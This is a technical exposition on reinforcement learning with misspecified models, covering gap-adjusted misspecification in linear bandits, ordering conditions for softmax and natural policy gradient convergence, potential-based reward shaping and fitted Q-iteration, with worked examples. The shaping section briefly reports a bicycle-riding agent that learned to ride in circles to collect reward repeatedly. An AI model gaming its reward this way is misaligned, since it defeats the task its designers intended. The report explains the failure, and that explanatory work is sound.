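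The features that hard instances need are ordinary, since Lattimore and colleagues note that random directions in a high-dimensional space have a fair chance of being nearly orthogonal. The errors are much more unusual, because they have to cancel the predicted reward of every arm but one. If the errors were instead random and unrelated to the features, then with d = 100, ρ = 0.01 and equal data on 1,000 arms in random directions, they would typically shift a prediction by about 0.003 or less. The worst case allows a shift of about 0.1.

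## Errors that shrink near the best action

The worst-case bounds allow an error of ρ on every arm, good or bad. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) let the permitted error depend on the arm. A good agent rarely plays terrible arms, so bad predictions for them should do little harm. Errors on nearly optimal arms matter more.

We write g_i for the gap of arm i. A model satisfies *gap-adjusted misspecification* with constant c, where 0 ≤ c < 1, if some θ gives

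|φ_i·θ − μ_i| ≤ c·g_i for every arm i.

With c = 0.05, the prediction may be off by 0.5 points for an arm 10 points below the best, but by only 0.005 points for an arm 0.1 points below.

### The right ranking exists, but least squares may miss it

A θ that meets this condition always ranks the best arm first. The best arm has a gap of zero, so θ predicts its reward μ_best exactly. For any other arm,

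φ_i·θ ≤ μ_i + c·g_i = μ_best − (1 − c)·g_i,

which is less than μ_best because c is below 1.

This doesn't guarantee learning, because least squares may settle on a different θ. Take the two arms with features 3 and 1 and rewards (2, −1). The parameter θ = 2/3 predicts arm 1's reward exactly, but its prediction for arm 2 is 2/3, which is 5/3 too high. Arm 2 has a gap of 3, so the condition holds with c = 5/9. Yet, as we saw, a greedy agent can get stuck on arm 2, because more data on that arm pulls the estimate away from 2/3.

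For these two features, any c below 1/3 rules out this failure. When c is this small and arm 1 is best, arm 2's reward must be positive, which puts the instance in the robust region. With more features, the known guarantees require a much smaller c.

### How small c must be for LinUCB

Liu, Yin and Wang proved that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when c is small enough. A longer version of their work, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, gives the requirement as

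c < 1 / (8d·√log(1 + TB²/(dσ²))),

where σ measures the noise and B is the largest length of a feature vector times the largest length of a parameter vector. If B = 1, σ = 1/2 and T is a million, c must be below about 0.032 for one feature and 0.0035 for ten.

The requirement comes from the confidence set. In the robust region, Banerjee and Gopalan compare LinUCB's estimate with a noiseless fit to the same plays, so the model's errors cancel. Here the estimate is compared with the fixed θ that meets the condition, so the errors remain, and the confidence set has to be wide enough to contain this θ despite them. Let β be the width of the set, so an arm's bonus is β·w, where w is the arm's uncertainty as before.

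1. If the set contains θ, the standard argument bounds the predicted shortfall of the arm played by 2βw. The true gap is at most 1/(1 − c) times this.
2. The squares of w over T rounds add up to at most order d·log T. The squared gaps of the arms played therefore add up to at most order β²d·log T.
3. The model's errors shift the estimate by at most √d times the square root of the summed squared errors, measured on the same scale as β. Each error is at most c times the gap of the arm played, so by step 2 the shift is at most of order c·d·β·√(log T).
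4. This shift has to fit inside the set, along with the noise. It does if c·d·√(log T) is small enough, since the shift is then only a fraction of β.

The proof needs the stricter bound on c in step 4. With a larger c, the width required in one round could exceed the previous round's by a constant factor, and β would have to grow exponentially. With c below the bound, regret is at most of order d√T/(1 − c). LinUCB doesn't require c as an input.

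The bound on c shrinks as T grows, but c is fixed by the problem, so for any c above zero the theorem stops applying at some horizon. When T is a trillion, 1/(8d√(log T)) is about 0.024 for one feature and 0.0024 for ten. The longer version plays this down by noting that 1/√(log T) is still about 0.19 at that horizon, which leaves out the factor 1/(8d).

Because the condition requires an exact prediction for the best arm, it also depends on the zero point of the reward. A weaker version in the same paper instead requires the model's gap for each arm to be between 1 − c and 1 + c times the true gap. The rewards (20, 18) fail the original condition, since a θ that fits arm 1 exactly is off by 11.3 on arm 2, whose gap is only 2. But θ = 1 predicts 3 and 1, which also differ by 2, so the rewards meet the weaker version with c = 0. LinUCB's regret bound holds under the weaker version if the agent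 adds an intercept to its model, with d + 1 in place of d.

### A constant that does not depend on T

Two papers removed the dependence on T by eliminating arms in phases. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) did so first. The longer version of Liu, Yin and Wang's work, from January 2025, did so independently, with the explicit condition c ≤ 1/(16√d).

The algorithm in the 2025 paper is the elimination method of Lattimore and colleagues with a different threshold for dropping arms. Suppose the largest gap among the remaining arms is g. The model's error on each of them is then at most c·g. A good sampling distribution amplifies these errors by at most √(2d), so they shift any prediction by at most

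√(2d)·g/(16√d) ≈ 0.09·g.

With enough data to reduce the noise as well, the agent can safely drop the arms whose gaps are close to g. This shrinks the largest remaining gap, and so the errors that matter in the next phase are smaller too. If every arm instead had a fixed error of ρ, this process would stall once the gaps fell to about ρ√d.

With K arms, d features and T rounds, regret is at most of order √(dT·log(KT)). If every inferior arm has a gap of at least g_min, regret is also at most of order d·log(KT)/g_min. The agent changes its sampling plan only between phases, around 15 times in a million rounds with ten features, which suits problems where results arrive in batches.

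Liu, Yin and Wang had conjectured that some constant c would be enough for sublinear regret in every dimension. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues disproved this by adapting the hidden-arm construction from the previous section. In that construction, inner products between different feature vectors are at most c in absolute value, so the θ that exactly fits the hidden arm mispredicts every other arm by at most c times that arm's gap. The instance therefore meets the gap-adjusted condition with this c. With 10,000 features, c = 0.105 allows about a million arms, and the agent still has to search through them. In general, sublinear regret is impossible once c exceeds 1/√d by a logarithmic factor.

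Because of these limits, the theorems cover only fairly accurate models. The 2025 paper describes its problems as "heavily misspecified" and illustrates the condition with c = 0.7, but its theorem requires c ≤ 0.0625 even with one feature. Since the theorem also assumes that rewards differ by at most 1, no prediction may be off by more than about 0.006 when there are 100 features. The theorems still improve on the worst-case bounds because such errors no longer cause a loss in every round.

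### Treating errors as corrupted rewards

Liu, Tajdini and colleagues also found a more general approach. In a bandit with *corrupted rewards*, the true rewards are linear, but an adversary can alter the rewards the agent sees. Algorithms for this problem have regret of at most A√T + B·C, where C is an upper limit on the total corruption, and A and B grow at most logarithmically with T. The agent must know C in advance.

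A misspecified bandit looks the same to the agent. Its rewards are those of a linear model plus an "alteration" equal to the model's error on the arm played. Under the gap-adjusted condition, the total corruption is at most c times the regret. This seems circular, since the agent needs a limit on corruption to control its regret, but we can choose a limit that is consistent with the result. Leaving out noise, the argument runs:

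1. Set the limit to C = A√T/B. As long as corruption stays below it, regret in the linear problem is at most 2A√T.
2. True regret is at most 1/(1 − c) times as large. If c ≤ 1/2, it is at most 4A√T.
3. Total corruption is then at most 4cA√T, which is within the limit if c ≤ 1/(4B).

For linear bandits, B is of order d·log T, so c must be below about 1/(d·log T). This is slightly stricter than the requirement for LinUCB and much stricter than 1/√d, but the argument treats the algorithm as a black box and carries over to other problems.

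One of these is the *linear MDP*, where each state and action has a feature vector and the probabilities of the next state are linear in it. The gap-adjusted version allows errors in these probabilities, but for every policy, their expected total over an episode of H steps must be at most c times the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward. If c is below about 1/(dH), some algorithm has regret of order √(d³H²T), up to logarithmic factors. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues believe this is the first such result for reinforcement learning.

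They write that the MDP may be far from linear, as long as it looks approximately linear under good policies. But c is so small that it severely limits how far from linear the MDP can be. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than H, so the expected total error under any policy is at most about 1/d. The model can therefore be badly wrong only in states that no policy reaches often.

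### Comparing ρ with the smallest gap

For contextual bandits, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler condition. Up to a logarithmic factor, ρ must be below the smallest gap across all contexts, divided by √d. The model need not be exact for the best arm, but the condition becomes very strict if even one arm is almost as good as the best.

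For example, suppose three arms each have one feature, with values 1, 0.999 and 0.05, and their rewards are 1, 0.999 and 0.01. With θ = 1, the only error is 0.04 on the third arm, whose gap is 0.99, so the gap-adjusted condition holds with c of about 0.04. But ρ is 0.038, which is 38 times the smallest gap.

Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, is LinUCB except that the agent adds a round to its regression data only if the uncertainty w of the arm it played was above a threshold. This helps because model errors widen the confidence set by ρ√n, where n is the number of observations in the fit. Standard LinUCB keeps every observation, so this term keeps growing. DS-OFUL keeps only a limited number however long it runs, because each one reduces the uncertainty. In the rounds it discards, the uncertainty is so low that any loss would be smaller than the smallest gap, so the arm it played must have been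 the best one.

With high probability, total regret is then at most of order d²/gap, which doesn't depend on T. But the agent must know the smallest gap to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, doesn't need to know the gap because it works through thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its regret is of the same order but with a larger constant.

The experiments ran the algorithms for 10,000 rounds on 100 arms with 16 features, errors of 0.02, and a smallest gap of about 0.18. All figures are averages over eight runs.

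| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, threshold 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

A good threshold reduces regret by about 40% compared with LinUCB, but a threshold that is too high makes the agent discard data it needs. LinUCB still does well, losing only 0.005 per round by the end. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because its constants would require errors about 300 times smaller, so its condition is far from necessary.

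In a second experiment, the agent saw an image of a cat and an image of a dog and had to pick the cat, using 512 features from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues first kept only the images that a linear model fitted with an error of at most 0.01, about 15% of the data. With a limit of 0.5, they kept more than 80%. A linear model can still separate the cats from the dogs at that limit, but DS-OFUL did worse than with smaller errors, whatever the threshold. As with the rewards (2, −1), having a θ with the right ranking was not enough for the algorithm to do well.

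### Comparison with the robust region

The gap-adjusted condition and the robust region each include instances that the other excludes. The rewards (20, 18) are in the robust region but fail the original gap-adjusted condition. They also fail the condition on the smallest gap, and Banerjee and Gopalan use such instances to distinguish their result from that of Zhang and colleagues.

An example of the opposite case has three arms with features (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) and rewards 1, 0.002 and 0. With θ = (0.0005, 1), the model predicts arm 1 exactly and is off by 0.0015 on each of the others, whose gaps are about 1. So c is about 0.0015, which is small enough for LinUCB over any realistic horizon. But a fit to arms 2 and 3 alone gives θ = (0.002, −2), which predicts −2 for arm 1 and ranks arm 2 first, so the instance is outside the robust region.

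| Condition | What it assumes | Algorithms it covers | (20, 18) | (1, 0.002, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-adjusted error | some θ has an error of at most c times the gap on every arm, with c below about 1/(d√log T) or 1/(16√d) | LinUCB for the first limit on c, phased elimination for the second | no | yes |
| Small ρ relative to the gap | ρ is below about the smallest gap divided by √d | DS-OFUL, SupLinUCB | no | yes |
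| Robust region | every basic solution ranks the best arm first | ε-greedy, LinUCB | yes | no |

The first two conditions limit the size of the model's errors and rely on the algorithm to collect suitable data, while the robust region does neither.

In the three-arm instance, a greedy agent that starts by playing arms 2 and 3 once each, without noise, stays on arm 2 forever and loses almost 1 point per round. LinUCB would try arm 1 almost immediately, because plays of arms 2 and 3 give almost no information about the second feature. One play of arm 1 then corrects the ranking, unless the agent has already played each of the other two arms about a million times.

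## Four actions under policy gradient: when ranking matters more than accuracy

So far, the agent has fitted a reward model and then chosen an arm from its predictions. Policy gradient methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Limited features are still a problem because they restrict which policies the parameters can express.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper they first presented at NeurIPS 2023, studied two such methods in bandits where the true rewards are known. An agent that knows the rewards could simply pick the largest. The point of the setting is that it removes noise and missing data, so any failure comes from the features or from the update rule. (The reward is also the right one, unlike in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*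 (2026), where policy gradient maximizes a proxy reward.)

### Scores and two ways to change them

A *log-linear policy* gives each arm a score φ_a·θ and plays arm a with probability

π(a) = exp(φ_a·θ) / Σ_b exp(φ_b·θ).

An arm whose score is 3 points higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be played. The policy never plays any arm with certainty, but it can get as close to certainty as we like if θ is long enough.

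Let V = Σ_a π(a)μ_a be the policy's expected reward. The *softmax policy gradient* follows the slope of V with step size η:

θ ← θ + η Σ_a π(a)(μ_a − V)φ_a.

Arms with rewards above V move θ towards their features, and arms with rewards below V move it away. Each arm's effect is proportional to its probability, so an arm that the policy almost never plays has almost no effect.

The *natural policy gradient*, in the version Mei and colleagues use, instead adds a multiple of a least-squares fit:

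θ ← θ + η (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀμ.

This is the least-squares fit to the true rewards, with equal weight on every arm. Its predictions μ̂ = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀμ are the *projected rewards*, the linear combination of the features closest to μ. Each step adds η·μ̂ to the scores.

### The same four vectors in three arrangements

Mei and colleagues compare the methods on three examples with four arms, two features and rewards (9, 8, 7, 6). The examples use the same four feature vectors and differ only in which arm has which vector. Each axis has two vectors pointing in opposite directions, one twice as long as the other, so raising an arm's score lowers the score of the arm opposite it. We can tell the examples apart by which arm is opposite arm 1, the best one.

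| Opposite arm 1 | Features of arms 1 to 4 | Approximation error | Projected rewards | Natural gradient ends on | Softmax gradient ends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm 3 | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.23 | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | arm 1 | arm 1 |
| arm 2 | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.32 | 4, −2, −1, 2 | arm 1 | arm 2 from some starts |
| arm 4 | (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.56 | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | arm 2 | arm 1 |

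The approximation error here is the length of the vector μ − μ̂. If we instead use the largest error on a single arm, ρ is about 7.7, 8.3 and 8.0 in the three examples. These errors are more than twice the largest gap, which is 3, but they are too similar to explain why the outcomes differ.

They also make earlier guarantees useless here. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) bounds the loss of a natural gradient method by the sum of a term that shrinks with training and a term for approximation error. When arm 1 is opposite arm 3, the error term alone is at least 28, although no policy can lose more than 3.

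If the longer vector of a pair belongs to an arm with reward L and the shorter one to an arm with reward S, their projected rewards are (4L − 2S)/5 and (S − 2L)/5, respectively. With arm 1 opposite arm 3, for example, arm 1 gets (36 − 14)/5 = 4.4 and arm 3 gets (7 − 18)/5 = −2.2. With these rewards, the arm with the longer vector always gets the positive prediction. Arm 1 has the longer vector in the first two rows of the table and the shorter one in the last, where the natural gradient fails.

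### The natural gradient needs the right arm on top of one fit

Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm from every starting point if and only if that arm's projected reward is strictly higher than every other arm's.

The proof is short because every step adds the same vector. Each step multiplies the ratio of two arms' probabilities, π(k)/π(a), by exp(η(μ̂_k − μ̂_a)). If k has the highest projected reward, this factor is above 1 for every other arm a, so the probability of playing any arm but k shrinks exponentially. The ratio shrinks if a has a higher projected reward than k, and stays constant if the two are tied.

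With arm 1 opposite arm 3, arm 1's smallest lead is 2.8, over arm 4. Mei and colleagues started from θ = (6, 8), where arm 4 is e²⁸ times as likely as arm 1. With η = 0.2, the two arms become equally likely after 50 steps. The natural gradient took 85 steps in the plotted run, and the softmax gradient took 8.5 million from the same start. The softmax gradient is so slow because arm 1 starts with probability less than one in a trillion, and its effect on θ is proportional to that probability.

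Because the natural gradient moves in a straight line, it can pass through a good policy and end at a worse one. In another example, with six arms, the policy favours the best arm from about step 25 to step 60, then switches to the second-best arm and stays there. The direction depends only on the fit, so the updates continue in the same direction even after reaching a good policy.

### The zero point again

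Like the earlier models without an intercept, this fit depends on where the reward's zero is set. In the arrangement that fails, with arm 1 opposite arm 4, subtracting the average reward of 7.5 from every arm changes the projected rewards to 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and −1.8, and the natural gradient then reaches arm 1. A shift can also cause failure. With arm 1 opposite arm 3, subtracting 9 from every reward gives projected rewards of 0.8, 1, −0.4 and −2, and the natural gradient ends on arm 2.

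With an intercept, the natural gradient succeeds in all three arrangements. The intercept doesn't change the policy, because it adds the same amount to every score. The softmax gradient doesn't need an intercept, because it uses only the differences μ_a − V.

The standard natural gradient, described in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, differs from this version in two ways. It subtracts the policy's average from both the rewards and the features, which has the same effect as an intercept, and it weights the regression by the current policy instead of weighting all arms equally. The paper also analyses a variant, Q-NPG, that keeps these weights but does not subtract the averages.

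Weighting the fit by the current policy brings back the feedback between choices and estimates. For example, if Q-NPG runs with arm 1 opposite arm 3 and starts from θ = (−1, 1), arms 2 and 3 each begin with a probability of about 48%. The fit mostly reflects those two arms and predicts about −10 for arm 1. The next step makes arm 1 even less likely, so it counts for even less in the next fit, and the policy ends on arm 2. With equal weights, the natural gradient reaches arm 1 from the same start. This failure cannot occur in the robust region, because every weighting there ranks the best arm first.

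For a related reason, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) fits under a fixed distribution instead of using weights that change with the policy. This removes the need for an assumption about which actions each policy covers.

### How the softmax gradient gets stuck

When arm 1 is opposite arm 2, the second component of θ alone determines their scores, which are −2θ₂ and θ₂. Its slope is

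−2π(1)(9 − V) + π(2)(8 − V).

Arm 1's term in the gradient lowers θ₂, and arm 2's term raises it as long as V is below 8. If θ₂ is above 1, arm 1 has less than 5% of arm 2's probability, so arm 2's term outweighs arm 1's. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* that θ₂ then keeps rising, so the policy can never approach arm 1. Starting from θ = (6, 8), the policy ends on arm 2 and loses 1 point per round.

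The outcome here depends heavily on the starting point. If θ₂ is zero or negative, arm 1 is at least as likely as arm 2 and has a larger effect on θ₂, so θ₂ keeps falling. With small steps, the softmax gradient reaches arm 1 from the uniform policy, the obvious starting point, but it is not guaranteed to do so from every start.

Mei and colleagues trace the failure to the order of the arms. With arm 1 opposite arm 3, the parameters θ = (−1, −1) give scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the same order as the rewards. With arm 1 opposite arm 4, θ = (−3, −1) also gives the right order, with scores of 3, 2, −1 and −6. But with arm 1 opposite arm 2, no θ ranks all four arms correctly. Ranking arm 1 above arm 2 requires θ₂ < 0, and ranking arm 3 above arm 4 requires θ₁ < 0. Arm 2 then has a negative score and arm 3 a positive one, so they are in the wrong order.

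Their theorem for the softmax gradient has two conditions:

1. Some θ ranks all the arms in the order of their true rewards.
2. The features satisfy *non-domination*: φ_i·φ_i > φ_i·φ_j for every pair of different arms. In other words, if θ points along an arm's own feature vector, that arm ranks first.

By the theorem, the softmax gradient with a suitable constant step size then reaches the best arm from every start, even if the predictions are not close to the rewards. It isn't necessary for some θ to reproduce the order. No θ does in the six-arm example, and the softmax gradient still reached the best arm in the one run that Mei and colleagues report.

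The argument begins with a direction w whose scores s_a = φ_a·w have the right order. The slope of V along w is

Σ over pairs i < j of π(i)π(j)(s_i − s_j)(μ_i − μ_j).

Both differences in each term have the same sign, so the sum is always positive and the slope is never zero at any finite θ. If the steps are small, V rises with each one but has an upper limit, so the slope must shrink towards zero. That can happen only if θ grows without limit and the policy concentrates on a single arm.

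Suppose this arm, arm i, is not the best one. V never falls, so it must approach μ_i from below. If the most likely of the remaining arms is better than i, V eventually rises above μ_i, a contradiction. If that arm is worse than i, the gradient lowers the scores of the worse arms. Mei and colleagues argued that the gradient also raises the best arm's score, so that the best arm eventually overtakes the worse arms, which leads to the same contradiction.

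### A counterexample and a stronger condition

The last step of that argument is wrong because it assumes that the best arm's feature vector φ₁ is a direction that ranks the arms correctly, which the two conditions don't guarantee. Mei and colleagues found a counterexample to their own theorem. Lin and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, published the counterexample with a repair.

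The counterexample has three arms with features (0, −1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) and rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Both conditions hold. Suppose the policy plays arm 2 nearly always and arm 3 is the next most likely. Arm 3's reward is 0.5 below V, so the gradient moves θ away from arm 3's features and towards arm 2's, in the direction (−0.2, 0.3). Adding this vector to θ lowers arm 3's score by 0.2 and arm 1's by 0.3. Arm 1, the best arm, therefore falls further behind arm 3, the worst, at every step, and the policy stays on arm 2.

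For three arms, Lin and colleagues replace non-domination with

(φ₂ − φ₃)·(φ₁ − φ₃) > 0.

When the product is positive, a step that moves probability from arm 3 to arm 2 also raises arm 1's probability relative to arm 3's. In the counterexample, the product is −0.2. Changing arm 2's first feature from 0.6 to −0.3 raises the product to 0.7, and the softmax gradient then succeeds from every start. Lin and colleagues show that whenever the product is negative, the gradient fails from at least one start.

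With more arms, the condition covers every arm i that is better than both j and k:

(φ_i − φ_j)·(φ₁ − φ_k) ≥ 0,

with strict inequality if i is the best arm or if j and k are the same. This is strong enough to imply that some θ reproduces the ranking.

The proof is again by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the policy settles on an inferior arm a. Under the condition, once V is close enough to μ_a, the best arm's probability rises at every step relative to that of every arm worse than a. The probability outside arm a shrinks so slowly that its sum over all steps is infinite, so these relative gains add up without limit. Eventually, most of the remaining probability lies on arms better than a, which pushes V above μ_a and gives the contradiction.

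The new condition depends only on differences between feature vectors, as it should, because adding the same vector to every arm's features changes neither the log-linear policy nor the path its probabilities take under the softmax gradient. That same shift can change whether non-domination holds.

The new condition holds when arm 1 is opposite arm 3. It fails when arm 1 is opposite arm 4, because (φ₁ − φ₂)·(φ₁ − φ₃) is −1, so the repaired theorem doesn't cover that arrangement. The softmax gradient still succeeds there. Only the best arm, arm 1, and the worst, arm 4, use the first feature. Since V always lies between 6 and 9, every step raises arm 1's score and lowers arm 4's. Arm 1's score also grows without limit. If the policy settled on arm 2, arm 1 would eventually be far more likely than arms 3 and 4, so V would rise above 8. The same argument rules out settling on arm 3.

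### Exactly linear rewards are not enough

The softmax gradient can fail even when the features reproduce the rewards exactly. Mei and colleagues settled an open question by giving an example of this. Lin and colleagues gave a simpler pair of examples, both with zero approximation error.

| Features of arms 1 to 3 | Rewards | (φ₂ − φ₃)·(φ₁ − φ₃) | Softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) | 12, 8, 3 | 12 | always reaches arm 1 |
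| (8, 0), (2, 5), (2, 1) | 12, 8, 4 | −4 | can end on arm 2 |

In both problems, θ = (1.5, 1) predicts every reward correctly. The projected rewards therefore equal the true rewards, so the natural gradient solves both problems. In the second problem, arms 2 and 3 differ only in their second feature, so moving probability from arm 3 to arm 2 means raising θ₂. This also raises arm 3's score a little, while arm 1's score stays the same. A policy that starts at θ = (−3, −1.2) plays arm 3 almost always at first, then moves to arm 2 and stays there, where the reward is 4 points lower than the best arm's.

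This failure also requires a bad starting policy. With small steps, V always rises, and when some θ reproduces the ranking, the policy converges to a single arm. So if the starting policy's expected reward is at least that of the second-best arm, it must converge to the best arm. The uniform policy's expected reward is exactly 8 in this problem and 0.5 in the counterexample with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, so starting from it leads to the best arm in both.

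### Why the two methods need different conditions

The equal-weight natural gradient computes one fit and uses it for every update, so the outcome depends only on which arm has the highest prediction. When arm 1 is opposite arm 2, the fit predicts 2 for the worst arm and −2 for the second-best, but this does no harm because the best arm still has the highest prediction.

The softmax gradient recomputes its direction from the current policy, which may be concentrated on any arm. That direction then depends mainly on the arms that still have some probability. The order of the inferior arms matters because the policy may have to pass through them to reach the best arm. However, the softmax gradient does not require that any particular fit rank the best arm first. When arm 1 is opposite arm 4, the equal-weight fit ranks arm 1 third, but the softmax gradient never uses that fit.

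Checking these conditions requires the true rewards or at least their order, as the test for the robust region does, but it takes much less computation. The projection takes one regression, and a linear program can determine whether some θ reproduces the ranking. Both methods also require that some θ rank the best arm first, and the earlier condition on corners of the convex hull determines whether one does.

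### Step sizes and noisy rewards

The proofs for exact gradients assume steps small enough that V never falls. Lin and colleagues require η to be below 4/(9Rλ), where R bounds the size of the rewards and λ is the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ. With arm 1 opposite arm 3, R is 9 and λ is 5, so the limit is about 0.01. The plotted runs still reached arm 1 with η = 0.2.

Lin and colleagues also drop the assumption that the agent knows the rewards. In each round, the agent draws an arm from its policy, sees a noisy reward and divides it by the arm's probability to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Under the same feature condition, the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 if the step size is small enough. Their formula for the maximum step size depends on the gaps between the rewards, which the agent doesn't know. The formula is also extremely conservative, allowing a step size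 of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for the arrangement with arm 1 opposite arm 3.

A second theorem removes this limit and allows any constant step size, however large. The average loss still eventually falls like log(T)/T. The proof can no longer rely on V rising, so it considers the arms that the agent plays infinitely often and shows, starting with the worst, that the best arm becomes infinitely more likely than each of the others. This decline in loss may take a long time to begin, because with large steps V can oscillate or stay on a plateau.

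With small step sizes, the expected loss falls like 1/T, but the constant depends on how unlikely the policy becomes to choose the best arm during training. Lin and colleagues warn that softmax methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

### More than one state

These theorems all concern a bandit with a single state. In an MDP, the policy gradient replaces the fixed rewards μ with the current policy's Q-values, which change with the policy. Mei and colleagues sketch how the argument might extend to this case. Suppose some w ranks the actions in every state by their optimal Q-values. Near the optimal policy, the current Q-values have the same order, so each step still moves θ along w. Far from the optimal policy, the current Q-values may rank the actions differently, and the argument no longer holds.

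In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) note that the ordering conditions depend on there being finitely many actions, and that it remains unclear how they apply to MDPs. They prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in MDPs with continuous states and actions. Their objective includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and their theorem requires the features to reproduce every policy's Q-values exactly, up to a constant in each state that acts as an intercept.

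## A two-stage decision problem: wrong values passed back in time

A bandit agent uses its predictions only to compare actions. An agent in an MDP also uses them to compare the states its actions lead to, so an error in the value of a later state can change what it does earlier. Banerjee and Gopalan illustrate their result for MDPs with a problem that has three states and two stages. We can give it these rewards:

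| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | state 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | state 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | end |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | end |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | end |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | end |

Every episode starts in state 1. The best policy takes action 2 there and action 1 in state 3, for a total reward of 10. In state 1, action 1 has the higher immediate reward, but a policy that takes it gets at most 1.5 in total.

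### Wrong rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose someone adds 20 points to the reward for moving to state 2 and subtracts 20 from both rewards in state 2. Action 1 in state 1 now gives 20.5, and the two actions in state 2 give −19 and −20. Three of the six rewards are wrong by 20 points, but the total reward along every path is unchanged, so the best policy is too.

This is an example of *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that we can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

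F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal. Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is 20 for state 2 and zero elsewhere.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Each later state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. The Q-value of action a in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the Q-values of all actions in s by the same amount. Shaping is therefore like adding a constant to all of a bandit's rewards, with a separate constant for each state.

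The only other change that is safe in every MDP is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found that an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again. With an undiscounted potential, riding away from the goal would have lost the agent as much reward as riding towards it gained. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of this kind to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. If the optimal policy only needs to stay optimal in one task, more changes are allowed, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all of them.

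These results concern the optimal policy, which an agent with a limited model may not find. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting from Q-values set by the potential. Shaping can do more than change the starting point when the model has few parameters, because with shaping the model has to fit Q(s, a) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, a), and it may fit one much better than the other.

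### Fitted Q-iteration

*Fitted Q-iteration* learns Q-values from episodes recorded under a fixed *behaviour policy*, such as one that chooses actions at random. The model has separate parameters θ_h for each stage h, and H is the last stage.

1. Fit the stage-H model to the recorded rewards by least squares.
2. Go back one stage. For each recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, compute the target r + max over a′ of f(s′, a′), where f is the model just fitted for the following stage.
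3. Fit the current stage's model to these targets, again by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to stage 1. Then, in each state, choose the action with the highest prediction for that stage.

Every stage is an ordinary regression, but only the last stage's targets consist entirely of observed rewards, while earlier targets also depend on the fit for the next stage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a version of the method for evaluating a given policy. It calls this version a theoretical prototype of many popular algorithms and traces its problems to the way each target depends on the previous fit.

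If the stage-2 model's value for state 3 is 6 points too low, every target for an action that leads there is also 6 points too low. A stage-1 model that fits its targets perfectly reproduces this error, and more data does not remove it.

### A difference of 9 shrinks to 1.07

In the second stage of their example, Banerjee and Gopalan use their tube, whose predictions consist of a common level plus deviations of a fixed overall size. Suppose this size is 1 and the behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random, so all four second-stage actions appear equally often.

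The average of the second-stage rewards (1, 0, 10, 0) is 2.75. The deviations from it are −1.75, −2.75, 7.25 and −2.75, a vector of length √70.75, or about 8.41. The least-squares fit keeps the average and divides the deviations by 8.41, so the predictions are 2.54, 2.42, 3.61 and 2.42.

The targets in state 1 are therefore 0.5 + 2.54 = 3.04 for action 1 and 0 + 3.61 = 3.61 for action 2. The agent correctly chooses action 2, even though the predicted value of state 3 is 6.4 points too low. A tube for the first stage keeps the order of the two targets, so we can ignore its errors.

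The agent chose correctly because action 1's immediate advantage was small. The best reward in state 3 is 9 points higher than the best reward in state 2, but the predicted difference is only 9/8.41, or 1.07. So the agent takes action 1 whenever its immediate reward is above 1.07, although it should do so only when that reward is above 9.

| Immediate reward of action 1 | True best totals for actions 1 and 2 | Targets for actions 1 and 2 | Choice | Loss |
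|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 10 | 3.04 and 3.61 | action 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 and 10 | 3.64 and 3.61 | action 1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 6 and 10 | 7.54 and 3.61 | action 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 13 and 10 | 14.54 and 3.61 | action 1 | 0 |

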